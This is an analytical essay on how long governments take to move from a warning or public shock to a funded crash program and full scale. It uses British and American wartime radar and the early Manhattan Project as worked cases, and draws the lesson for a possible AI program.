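# How long governments take to launch crash programs after a trigger, and what that means for AI

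## What counts as a crash program, and how its delay is measured

A crash program is a technical effort to which a state gives exceptional money and priority in order to reach a set goal as fast as possible. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Governments have also run crash programs for radar, synthetic rubber, a moon landing and COVID-19 vaccines. Each followed a trigger, meaning either a warning from experts or a public shock, and each took time to get from that trigger to working laboratories and factories. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that delay a practical concern, because a government that decided tomorrow that AI was an emergency would still need time to get a large program running.

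In the United States, as of early December 2026, a president could order a crash program in a day but probably could not fund it that quickly. Federal agencies are funded by a stopgap budget law that expires on December 11 and holds most programs at the previous year's level, as GovConWire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Under the text in the *Congressional Record* (2026), agencies may not, with some listed exceptions, use this money for any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. A president who wanted an AI program that week would have to get a new appropriation from Congress or find an account that the stopgap does not cover. Franklin Roosevelt found such an account in June 1940, when he paid for a new committee of weapons scientists out of his discretionary budget, as Gross and Sampat (2021) recount in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to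 COVID-19*. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether one measures to the order, to the creation of a funded organization, or to full operation.

### What qualifies and what does not

The economists Gross and Sampat describe crisis problems as urgent, high-stakes and often unanticipated. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), they contrast research on such problems with ordinary research. In peacetime, a government funds work that private markets would neglect, hoping for long-run growth. In a crisis, it wants to solve a specific problem and limit its losses, and it has to rely on existing basic knowledge. A grant scheme for AI research is therefore not a crash program, however generous, if nobody has to deliver a specific result.

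Size is harder to define. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) found no clear threshold for a Manhattan-scale AI effort, but they offered a rough estimate of ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, spent under strategic pressure. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, which in 2020 would have meant something like $80 billion a year. Ordinary big science is far cheaper and slower. The Human Genome Project ran for 13 years at the equivalent of $400 million a year, and the ITER fusion reactor was due to average just under $2 billion a year over 12 years of construction. Both had a clear goal and serious engineering, but no government thought that finishing late would lose it a war.

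A crash program is better identified by whether its funding matched the task and whether it took precedence over other work. A fixed share of GDP would be a poor test, because some urgent goals cost less than an atomic bomb or a moon landing.

The definition excludes regulation, because a rule that constrains companies does not commit the state to building anything. It also excludes announcements without money. For fiscal 2027 the Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act, the main US law for steering industry toward defense needs. Congress had appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The $30.4 billion is only what the department would like to spend, so it does not show that a program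 exists.

### Six dates and two lags

An invented example illustrates how the delay is measured. On March 1, 2030, plant scientists tell a country's agriculture minister that a new fungus could wipe out its wheat. The minister does nothing. On September 10, 2032, the government announces that the harvest has failed, and the news is on every front page. The prime minister orders a fungicide program three weeks later. In November, parliament funds it and a director takes office. A pilot plant ships the first effective batch in February 2034, and the main factories are running by May.

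| Date | What it marks | Evidence that fixes it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A credible expert statement of a threat or opportunity reaches people able to act on it | A dated letter, report or meeting, with a known recipient | March 1, 2030 |
| Shock | A public event makes the threat or opportunity plain to leaders and voters | The date of the event | September 10, 2032 |
| Launch decision | Someone with authority orders the program | A signed order or a minute of the decision | October 1, 2032 |
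| Funded program | An organization exists with a head, a mandate and money on the scale of the task | An appropriation or contract, and an appointment | November 15, 2032 |
| First usable result | A working product first serves the program's purpose | A delivery, a successful test or first use | February 15, 2034 |
| Full scale | The main facilities are running, or staff or spending is at its peak | Plant start-up dates, payrolls, spending by year | May 15, 2034 |

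The launch lag is the time from the trigger to the funded program. Here it is 66 days if the trigger is the failed harvest, or two years and eight and a half months if the trigger is the scientists' visit. The scale-up lag is the time from the funded program to full scale, which is 18 months here regardless of the trigger. The first usable result arrives three months before full scale in this case, but it can also arrive after full scale if the factories are built before anyone has a working product.

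The wheat program took either nine weeks or almost three years to launch, depending on which trigger one counts from, so every launch lag must be reported with its trigger. The lag from a warning includes the time it took to persuade people, while the lag from a shock mostly measures how fast a government acts once nobody needs persuading. For AI, which lag is more relevant depends on whether one expects a shock at all, and on whether it would come early enough to be useful.

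Warnings are also much harder to date than shocks. In hindsight one can nearly always find someone who saw the problem coming, and the earlier the warning one chooses, the slower the government appears. That is why a warning counts only if it reached someone able to act on it; an article that no official read does not count. Even then, a long delay can be due to immature science rather than slow officials. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to break the problem into parts that engineers could work on.

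A government can also fund a program on a warning alone, before any shock. The lag from the shock is then negative, and only the lag from the warning measures how fast the government launched the program.

### When the record is untidy

Programs seldom have a single clear date for each row. For example, on June 14, 1940, the day Paris fell, a small group led by the engineer Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that the country was unprepared for modern war. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee 13 days later, on June 27. But the committee began with eight people and no appropriation of its own. Its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), was not set up until an executive order of June 28, 1941, with money from Congress. Measured to that date, the launch lag is a year and two weeks.

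The date a program reached full scale is no easier to determine. By Gross and Sampat's figures, the two bodies committed $6.2 million in the first fiscal year and $167.5 million in the peak year, which ran from July 1944 to June 1945. But spending had reached 85% of that peak two years earlier, so using the peak year as the date of full scale would put it about two years too late.

Several working rules follow:

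- **A case is one goal, not one agency.** OSRD ran dozens of projects at once, and its founding date says little about when radar or penicillin had money on the scale of the task.
- **Money counts from when it let work start.** OSRD's contractors almost always began under letters of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. Where only the contract survives, its date is the latest possible one.
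- **Spending that levels off counts from the start of the plateau**, with the peak year given beside it. A figure for a fiscal year fixes the date only to within twelve months.
- **Documents from the time outrank later accounts.** If two good sources still disagree, the lag is a range. Averaging them would produce a date on which nothing happened.

Sources that give different start dates are often dating different events. One historian uses "start" for the order and another for the appropriation, so the two dates belong in different rows of the table. If a program had not started, or had not reached full scale, when observation ended, the case is censored, meaning that only a minimum delay is known. The comparison should keep that minimum instead of dropping the case.

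### Priority ratings and the Defense Production Act

Money does not help much if the supplier of a vital part has a full order book. A priority rating is a government ranking that obliges suppliers to fill some orders before others. In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives the government the power to issue these ratings. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 for the Korean War and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules lists two grades. Orders rated DO go ahead of unrated orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. Suppliers must comply even if this harms customers who placed unrated orders earlier, according to the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026). Title III of the Act also lets the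 president offer loans and purchase commitments to companies that expand production.

A rating on its own is weak evidence of a crash program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Production Act* (2025) that the agencies it examined had placed over 2.5 million ratings between fiscal 2018 and 2024. The vast majority of Defense Department contracts carry a DO rating, according to a guide for industry on the website of NDIA, a defense trade association, and very few programs get DX, so a DX rating is stronger evidence. Ratings also don't always work as the law intends. The Defense Department told GAO that companies did not always understand how to pass them down the supply chain.

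The Act lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals. When the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026, the same day as the stopgap budget. A reform bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would let the president use ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under the bill, an AI program would need a declaration before it could get priority for chips or transformers.

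### AGI, short timelines and the choice of cases

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Levin and Maas use a stricter definition, which requires at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain. "Short timelines" is the view that AGI, or AI that would transform the world about as much, will arrive within a few years. A crash program that needs three years to reach full scale is too late if AGI is two years away, although it would be quick if AGI were twenty years away.

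The main cases are radar, the atomic bomb, synthetic rubber (with penicillin alongside it), the American response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and COVID-19 vaccines. Each had a goal that can be stated in one sentence, a dated trigger, and enough records to fill in most of the table. They are not a random sample, because people write histories of programs that worked, and famous successes are therefore over-represented. Including a group of alarms from 1973 to 2024 that led to slow or abandoned programs only partly corrects for this. The cases are also not independent of one another. Gross and Sampat note that Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program of 2020, was explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project. Some of its speed may come from having had an earlier crash program to copy.

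## Radar in Britain and the United States, 1934–1943

Britain built the first national radar network because it had no other way to find bombers before they arrived. In 1918 its fighters could take off as raiders crossed the coast and might still catch them. By the early 1930s bombers flew twice as fast, so fighters had to be ordered up while the enemy was still some miles out to sea, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history hosted on ibiblio. Huge concrete "acoustic mirrors" that collected engine noise were meant to give enough warning, but trials in Kent were disappointing. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, then a leading member of the government, said that the bomber would always get through.

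### The warning and the Daventry test

A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, arranged for a senior air force officer to watch one of these listening devices at work, but a passing milk cart ruined the demonstration, according to the history website Purbeck Radar. Rowe then went through the ministry's files on air defense. There were only 53, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, and he found little real science in them. He wrote a memo to his director, H. E. Wimperis, warning that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless science found a new method of defense. On November 12, 1934, Wimperis asked the Secretary of State for Air for a committee of outside scientists. The committee, chaired by the chemist Henry Tizard, first met on January 28, 1935. Bournemouth University says it was approved less than five months after Rowe's memo,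 which dates the memo to about June 1934.

Wimperis first asked Robert Watson-Watt, the head of a government radio research station, whether a death ray of radio energy could disable an aircraft or its crew. It could not. Austin (1999) calculates in *Precursors to Radar* that a simple antenna would have needed about five gigawatts to warm a pilot by 2°C. But Watson-Watt's assistant Arnold Wilkins found that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it.

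Austin reconstructs the calculation, which needs only textbook formulas. A bomber's wings, about 25 meters across, act as an antenna for waves twice that length. Suppose the bomber is 6 km up and 6 km away along the ground, or 8.5 km from the transmitter. Each ampere in the transmitting antenna produces a field of 120 ÷ 8,500 volts per meter at the aircraft, or about 14 millivolts per meter. This field drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes through the wings, which radiate a field of about 15 microvolts per meter back at the ground. Broadcasting transmitters of the time ran at around 15 amperes, so after a generous allowance for losses, the echo would be roughly a tenth of a millivolt per meter, which ordinary receivers could pick up. Watson-Watt worried that the answer might be wrong by a factor of ten, but thought that even an error that large would not rule the method out.

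Watson-Watt's memo reached the Air Ministry on February 12, 1935. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for the air force's research, wanted proof. Two weeks later, on February 26, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry while Watson-Watt's team watched a receiver about six miles from the transmitter. One run was disappointing, but the other three gave clear echoes at up to eight miles.

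The team had built very little for the occasion. According to the Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*, the receiver came from the National Physical Laboratory, which had used it to study the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. The UK Solar System Data Centre's *1935* explains that the proposal combined two things physicists were already doing, measuring the distance to the ionosphere by radio and tracking thunderstorms by the direction of the storms' radio signals.

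Sources disagree about when the first money was provided. Austin writes that Dowding provided £10,000 before the test, while Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration* says the same sum came after it. The official history on ibiblio supports the later date, since in its account Dowding first asked for evidence and then got permission to spend more than the sum originally proposed. By May 13 a small team was at work at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast. This was quick, but the money paid for an experiment and was not enough to build a warning network.

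No shock prompted Britain's radar program. Watson-Watt (1945) wrote in *British Radar in WW2* that there was no new need in early 1935 and that every element of the solution had been available well before 1934. He thought the change came when people who could frame the military question met people who could answer it. The closest thing to a shock was Hitler's false claim, made privately to two visiting ministers in early spring 1935, that his air force was already as strong as Britain's. The Daventry test had already taken place by then. Britain's launch lag therefore has to be measured from a warning rather than a shock.

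### How radar works, and why it needed control rooms

A radar transmitter sends out a short, powerful burst of radio waves, then stops while the receiver picks up any echo. Radio waves take about ten millionths of a second to travel a mile out and a mile back, so an echo that returns after 200 millionths of a second comes from an aircraft about 20 miles away. The British coastal stations sent 25 bursts a second. With each burst, a spot of light drew a line across a screen, and each echo made a notch in the line whose position showed the aircraft's distance. The operator found the aircraft's bearing by turning a coil until the notch disappeared, and its height by comparing the signals from two antennas at different levels.

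Each radar station detected only the aircraft in front of it. A fighter pilot needed to know where to fly, but neighboring stations often reported the same raid at slightly different positions. In an exercise at Bawdsey in 1937, controllers sent pilots so many contradictory reports that Dowding could hear the bombers passing overhead while his staff were still trying to direct the fighters. The air force responded by having every station telephone its readings to a filter room, where staff combined them into a single picture and passed it on to the fighter controllers. Judkins (2008), in *Making vision into power*, treats the arrangement as a single acquisition, in which training, doctrine and organization needed as much attention as equipment. The website Air of Authority, a history of how the Royal Air Force organized itself, rates British radar as in many ways inferior to German radar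 at the time and attributes the British advantage to how the air force used it.

So the date the masts went up would be too early to count as full scale, because the stations also had to be sending usable information to people who knew what to do with it.

### Building Chain Home

The range at Orfordness grew quickly. By July 1935 the equipment could easily follow an aircraft to 25 miles, and practiced observers saw echoes at 35 or 40. Before the end of the year the Air Ministry had permission to build five stations around the Thames Estuary within six months, as the first part of a chain of about twenty. The £60,000 order went out on December 19. Bournemouth University's *Work at Bawdsey Manor* says that the Treasury set aside £1 million that month. The two sums are hard to reconcile, but both date from December, which is what matters for the lag. The government had refused that summer to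 pay for most of a plan for anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, so radar did well by comparison, though five stations were also cheap.

The ministry bought Bawdsey Manor, a nearby estate, for £24,000 as a research station and headquarters, and the scientists moved in during February 1936, according to Bawdsey Radar's *A world first*. But the masts went up slowly, and the air force had to postpone exercises planned for that autumn. In the summer of 1937, a year after all five stations should have been finished, only one worked satisfactorily. The transmitters were still almost laboratory equipment. Watson-Watt's team built only five of its first type, by hand and in great secrecy, and four of them went into the early stations of 1937–38, according to Science Museum Group's *Early ground radar transmitter, type TF3, and five valves, made at Bawdsey*.

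The Air Ministry calculated that if it finished the first five stations before starting on the other fifteen, the chain would not be ready before the spring of 1940. In August 1937 the Treasury agreed to pay for the whole system at once, and the ministry ordered equipment from three manufacturers. This was a considerable gamble, because only one station was working. The first five went into full-time operation in September 1938, during the Munich crisis. According to Austin, the network, by then called Chain Home, began work with twenty stations on April 7, 1939. Air of Authority lists nineteen that August, but the difference is too small to affect the lag.

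The launch lag, from Rowe's memo to the order for the first five stations, was about 18 months. It was 13 months if counted from November 12, 1934, when the warning reached a minister. One could also argue that the program didn't have enough money for the task until August 1937, when the Treasury paid for the full chain. That would make the launch lag just over three years and shorten the scale-up lag from about 40 months to about 20. Either way, about four years and ten months passed between the memo and a working network.

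That was soon enough, partly by luck. By the official history's count, heavy air attacks began in 1940, 66 months after Watson-Watt's discovery. If war had broken out over Munich, Britain would have had only five stations. Putting Chain Home first also delayed other work, because specialists and factories were scarce. Several devices for finding bombers at night were ready too late to help much when Britain most needed them. According to the official history, the choice was still right, because without the coastal stations Britain would probably have lost the air battle of 1940 and perhaps the war.

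### Bush's committee and its money

In the United States, the shock was the collapse of France. Vannevar Bush met with Roosevelt on June 12, 1940, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), though some accounts say June 14, the day Paris fell. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) existed by June 27, fifteen days after the earlier date. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Roosevelt approved Bush's plan for the committee in less than ten minutes. The fifteen days exclude the work Bush did before the meeting, when he cleared the plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies and made an ally of Harry Hopkins, one of Roosevelt's closest advisers.

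Roosevelt funded the committee with discretionary money, so it didn't have to wait for Congress. It also saved time by deciding, at its July 2 meeting, to contract out all its research instead of building its own laboratories. It spent part of the summer surveying universities' staff and equipment, and preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and buildings, even if they cost more. Specialist sections drafted proposals, the committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if a request was urgent.

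Each contract named a problem and a date for a final report, and left the method to the researchers. Many ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that good work would continue. The committee started more than 200 contracts in its first year.

Patent terms were harder to agree on. The first standard contract let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign it because they feared losing the right to use ideas from years of their own research. After long negotiations, the committee gave such companies the first right to patent inventions, while the government kept a free license for military use. Where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, as it did for radar, it normally kept the patents.

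NDRC could show that a weapon was feasible, but it was supposed to leave development to the armed forces, and it was not responsible for medicine. A year later, Roosevelt's (1941) *Executive Order 8807* created OSRD to fill these gaps and placed it inside the Office for Emergency Management, an existing part of his executive office. Bush ran OSRD, NDRC became one of its branches, and Congress now provided the money.

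Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $39.6 million in fiscal year 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold increase in two years. The attack on Pearl Harbor came partway through fiscal year 1941–42. These sums cover everything the organization did, including early uranium research and work on penicillin, but radar was NDRC's largest program. The president's own money was enough to start the work, but nearly all the later growth depended on Congress, and much of it on the country being at war.

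### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

Chain Home used waves many meters long, which needed huge antennas and spread out over a wide area. A narrow beam requires an antenna many wavelengths across, so an aircraft could carry such an antenna only if the wavelength was about ten centimeters or less. It was difficult to generate enough power at these wavelengths. According to Watson-Watt, about ninety physicists who came to study the coastal stations in the spring of 1939 immediately saw the need to do so. A team at Birmingham University worked on the problem, and its member J. T. Randall produced the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that generated far more power at these wavelengths than anything before it. The British company GEC turned it into a compact tube that gave 3 kilowatts at first and 15 with a better cathode, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024). In September 1940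 an experimental British set on land detected a surfaced submarine 11 km away.

That autumn Tizard led a mission to the United States to exchange military secrets, and it brought a magnetron. NDRC already had a section for microwaves, as these very short waves are known, but the existing technology was too primitive for military use. Once it had the magnetron, the committee set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Work began on November 10, 1940, several months before MIT's contract was final, with about 20 scientists under the physicist Lee DuBridge. By January they were testing radar sets from the roof. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

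Its leaders had expected manufacture to be fairly simple, with researchers handing over a working model and a company copying it in quantity. But few companies had the facilities or experience to make radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. Each manufacturer had to train engineers, obtain detailed specifications and test equipment, and fill small trial orders before it could take large ones. Some had to invent new ways to pack and ship the parts.

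In the arrangement that eventually worked, companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device and prepare drawings, then built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. By 1943 much of the laboratory's effort had shifted from research to engineering, production and deployment. If the government had paid only for research, it would have had very good prototypes but no mass-produced radar. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, over five times what OSRD spent on all research during the war.

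### How much of the American speed was borrowed

Radar is weak evidence that governments can act in weeks. In fifteen days, Roosevelt got only a committee of eight people with some money. The radar laboratory opened 149 days after Paris fell, and it started with the magnetron, which the British had already invented and which Gross and Sampat call the cornerstone of the American radar program. The Americans also had a head start of their own. The Naval Research Laboratory, the Army Signal Corps and the private laboratory of the financier Alfred Loomis had all experimented with radio detection before the war, MIT already had a few people with microwave experience, and firms such as Bell Labs and General Electric could supply components.

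The choice of shock also makes the Americans look faster. Counted from Germany's invasion of Poland in September 1939, the committee took almost ten months and the laboratory more than fourteen.

Borrowing was only part of the reason the United States moved quickly. Britain had the magnetron first and still went abroad for help, because the war was already straining its industry. The United States could use the magnetron within weeks because NDRC had existed since June and could hire a university without a finished contract. If Bush had waited for the magnetron before going to Roosevelt, the laboratory would probably have started months later. Without the magnetron, the laboratory would have had people and money but no adequate source of microwave power, and there is no way to know how long the Americans would have needed to invent one. The American launch lag is therefore a fair measure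 of how fast a government can organize around a technology that already works in a laboratory, but it is much too short an estimate for a technology that still has to be invented.

In the table, the American date for full scale is based on OSRD's total spending, which was already near its plateau in 1942–43. The Radiation Laboratory's staff did not peak until August 1945.

| | Britain: Chain Home | United States: Radiation Laboratory |
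|---|---|---|
| Warning | About June 1934 (Rowe's memo) | June 12, 1940 (Bush meets Roosevelt) |
| Shock | None before launch | June 14, 1940 (fall of Paris) |
| Launch decision | December 1935 | October 1940 |
| Funded program | December 19, 1935 (August 1937 for the whole chain) | November 10, 1940 |
| First usable result | Summer 1937 (one station) | After February 1941 (experimental sets for the Army) |
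| Full scale | April 7, 1939 | Between July 1942 and June 1943 |
| Launch lag from warning | About 18 months (38 for the whole chain) | 5 months |
| Launch lag from shock | Negative: funded almost four years before war began | 5 months |
| Scale-up lag | About 40 months (20 for the whole chain) | 20 to 32 months |

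## The atomic bomb, 1939–1952

When scientists first took the idea of an atomic bomb to Washington, they had nothing like the magnetron to build on. The bomb is therefore a better guide than American radar to how long a government takes to launch a program when the technology still has to be invented. The American program did very little for two years and then grew very quickly. Its launch lag ranges from eight months to almost three years, depending on which event counts as the trigger.

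### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split into two roughly equal pieces when hit by neutrons. This process, fission, releases a great deal of energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms. If every fission causes at least one more, the result is a chain reaction. American physicists heard the news at a conference in Washington on January 26, 1939.

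The first approach to the government came to nothing. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history released days after Hiroshima, says that the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi met Navy officials in March 1939, and that they were interested and asked him to keep them informed. Smyth, a physicist, sat on the government's uranium committee from 1941. In the summer of 1939, two Hungarian-born physicists, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, took the problem to Albert Einstein. In a letter to Roosevelt dated August 2, Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably working on it.

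The economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, explained the letter to him in person on October 11. Accounts differ on why this took ten weeks. DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* attributes the late delivery to the outbreak of war, while OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* says Roosevelt received the letter and then took over two months to see Sachs. Both date the meeting to October 11, so that is the safest date to count from.

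Roosevelt responded quickly, but on a small scale. He wrote to Einstein on October 19, 1939, that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). The board, known as the Uranium Committee and led by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, met two days later. On November 1 it reported that a bomb was possible and recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. By February 20, 1940, the Army and Navy had provided $6,000. The first real research contract, worth $40,000, took effect on November 1, 1940, more than a year after Sachs's visit.

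### Why the effort stayed small

Even the physicists doubted that a bomb would work. Only one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. By March 1940 experiments had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235 but not uranium-238. Fermi hoped to get a chain reaction in natural uranium by stacking it with graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to cause fission. Such a "pile", an early nuclear reactor, might drive a ship but would be much too big for a bomb. A slow-neutron reaction would also blow the metal apart before much of it had split. In 1939 Fermi saw little likelihood of a bomb, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a US Department of Energy history. The experiments of spring 1940 did not settle whether even a slow-neutron chain reaction was possible.

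Briggs was a cautious chairman. By the time his committee met on April 28, 1940, its members had heard that Germany had set aside a large part of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research. Most seem to have thought the work should go faster, but they made no definite recommendation because a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs was due soon. In 1941, when British reports on the bomb arrived, Briggs put them in his safe without showing them to his committee. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew to Washington to ask why nobody had replied.

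Briggs's superiors also disagreed about whether uranium research had any military relevance. They led NDRC, Bush's committee of weapons scientists, which had taken over the research in June 1940. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, who ran NDRC from mid-1941, said in September 1941 that he had argued for shelving the research until after the war. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee for security reasons. This excluded Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, who had raised the alarm, though the committee still consulted some of them.

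Bush wanted evidence that uranium would matter in the coming war, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The physicist Arthur Compton chaired it and reported on May 17, 1941. *Report of the Uranium Committee* estimated that just separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take three to five years in an optimistic case. In July the panel, which now included engineers, issued a second report and also promised no immediate applications. By November 1941 NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects together worth about $300,000, while the Radiation Laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars.

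Bush understandably preferred radar, which already worked and had an obvious use. But the calculation that eventually changed his mind did not need expensive experiments, and two physicists in Birmingham had done a rough version of it in early 1940.

### What the MAUD report changed

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazism, asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Neutrons are produced throughout the lump but escape only through its surface. If its radius doubles, its volume grows eightfold and its surface only fourfold, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Above a certain size, the critical mass, each generation of fissions is larger than the last and the lump explodes. Fast neutrons can do this in pure uranium-235, with no graphite to slow them down.

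Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Their estimate was too low by a factor of more than 70, mainly because they overestimated how easily uranium-235 splits. Their conclusion still held, since an aircraft could carry either amount. Their memo went to Henry Tizard, whose committee had backed radar, and that spring the British set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to investigate.

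The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief". It concluded that a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a factory costing about £5 million could make a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. It thought Britain could have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The British gave Bush these estimates along with a production method. As recently as May, the American reviewers had discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons.

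Bush and Conant saw a draft of the British MAUD report in July 1941, and the official copy arrived on October 3. They did not give it to the National Academy of Sciences' reviewers, so the Academy's third report, dated November 6, was an independent check. In it, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) warned that fission bombs might dominate warfare within a few years. The reviewers estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of isotope separation at $50–100 million.

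Bush briefed Roosevelt on October 9 without waiting for them. Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. He offered to find the money from a special source, but told Bush not to start production without asking again.

The British estimates were much too optimistic. The first bomb was ready a year and a half later than the MAUD Committee had forecast. The American program cost about $2.2 billion, although that paid for several kinds of plant and two kinds of bomb. Nobody can know whether a more accurate forecast would have persuaded Bush or put him off.

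### Pearl Harbor and the order to build

On December 6, 1941, Conant told the uranium scientists that the government would make an "all out" effort. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The decision to expand therefore came before the attack, but the attack made a far larger program possible. Smyth reports that on December 16 Bush was still talking about four or five million dollars for engineering plans and pilot plants. In March 1942 Roosevelt told Bush that time was "very much of the essence", and in May Conant was considering a commitment of $500 million.

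On June 17, 1942, Roosevelt approved a plan to build production plants, with the Army in charge of construction. The proposed budget for the next year gave the Army about $54 million and left about $30 million with OSRD, Bush's research agency. The Army formally created the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13 under Colonel James Marshall, who moved cautiously and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On September 17 the Army gave command of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for materials.

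The project's priority rating is a poor guide to how much the government cared about it. According to the Army's history, *General Priorities Program*, officials kept the overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The rating started at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But Groves's staff could give individual orders AAA, the highest rating, when they needed it.

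In December 1942, Bush (1942) asked in *Present Status and Future Program* for at least $315 million early in the new year, and on December 28 Roosevelt approved plans costing about $500 million. OSRD handed its research contracts over to the Army on May 1, 1943.

### One program, several launch lags

Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project. The best start date for a funded program is August 13, 1942, when the project had a commander, a mandate and tens of millions of dollars for construction. A stricter reader might choose December because of the $500 million. The table gives the lag in months from three triggers to each plausible start date.

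| Trigger | Go-ahead for research (October 9, 1941) | Order to build (June 17, 1942) | Manhattan District (August 13, 1942) | $500 million (December 28, 1942) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, October 11, 1939 | 24 | 32 | 34 | 39 |
| MAUD draft reaches Bush, July 1941 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | −2 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

The 13 months from the MAUD draft are probably the fairest measure of how long Washington took once experts could tell it what to build. Einstein could not tell it that in 1939, when he thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship. Counting from his letter makes the government look negligent, while counting from Pearl Harbor makes it look fast only because most of the persuading was already over.

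Still, the wait for scientific results explains only part of the 21 months between the letter and the MAUD draft. The Americans had many good nuclear physicists and could have asked Frisch and Peierls's question themselves. With a less cautious chairman or a clear instruction to look for a bomb instead of a power source, they might have answered it in 1940. But nobody could have built plutonium plants that early, because Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley did not discover plutonium until February 1941.

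### Five methods at once

In May 1942 Conant counted five ways to make bomb material that seemed about equally likely to work. Three separated uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is difficult because the two are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%. The other two used a nuclear reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which, like uranium-235, splits easily. Chemists can extract plutonium from the uranium because it is a different element.

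| Method | How it works | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas seeps through a barrier full of tiny holes, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster | Began production March 12, 1945 |
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws the heavier molecules outward | Canceled November 1942, after vibration kept breaking the parts |
| Electromagnetic | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply | First 200 grams delivered February 1944 |
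| Graphite pile | Graphite slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going | First production reactor started September 27, 1944 |
| Heavy-water pile | Water made with heavy hydrogen does the same job as graphite | Given up as a main route in 1943 |

None of these was close to working on an industrial scale. Gaseous diffusion, for example, uses uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules have a mass of 349 or 352, depending on the uranium isotope. The lighter molecules move √(352/349), or about 1.0043, times as fast, so one pass through a perfect barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only 0.43%. To get from 0.7% uranium-235 to 90%, that ratio has to grow about 1,260-fold, which takes roughly 1,700 passes. The electromagnetic method was even further from practical use, since a single instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram with the equipment of 1940.

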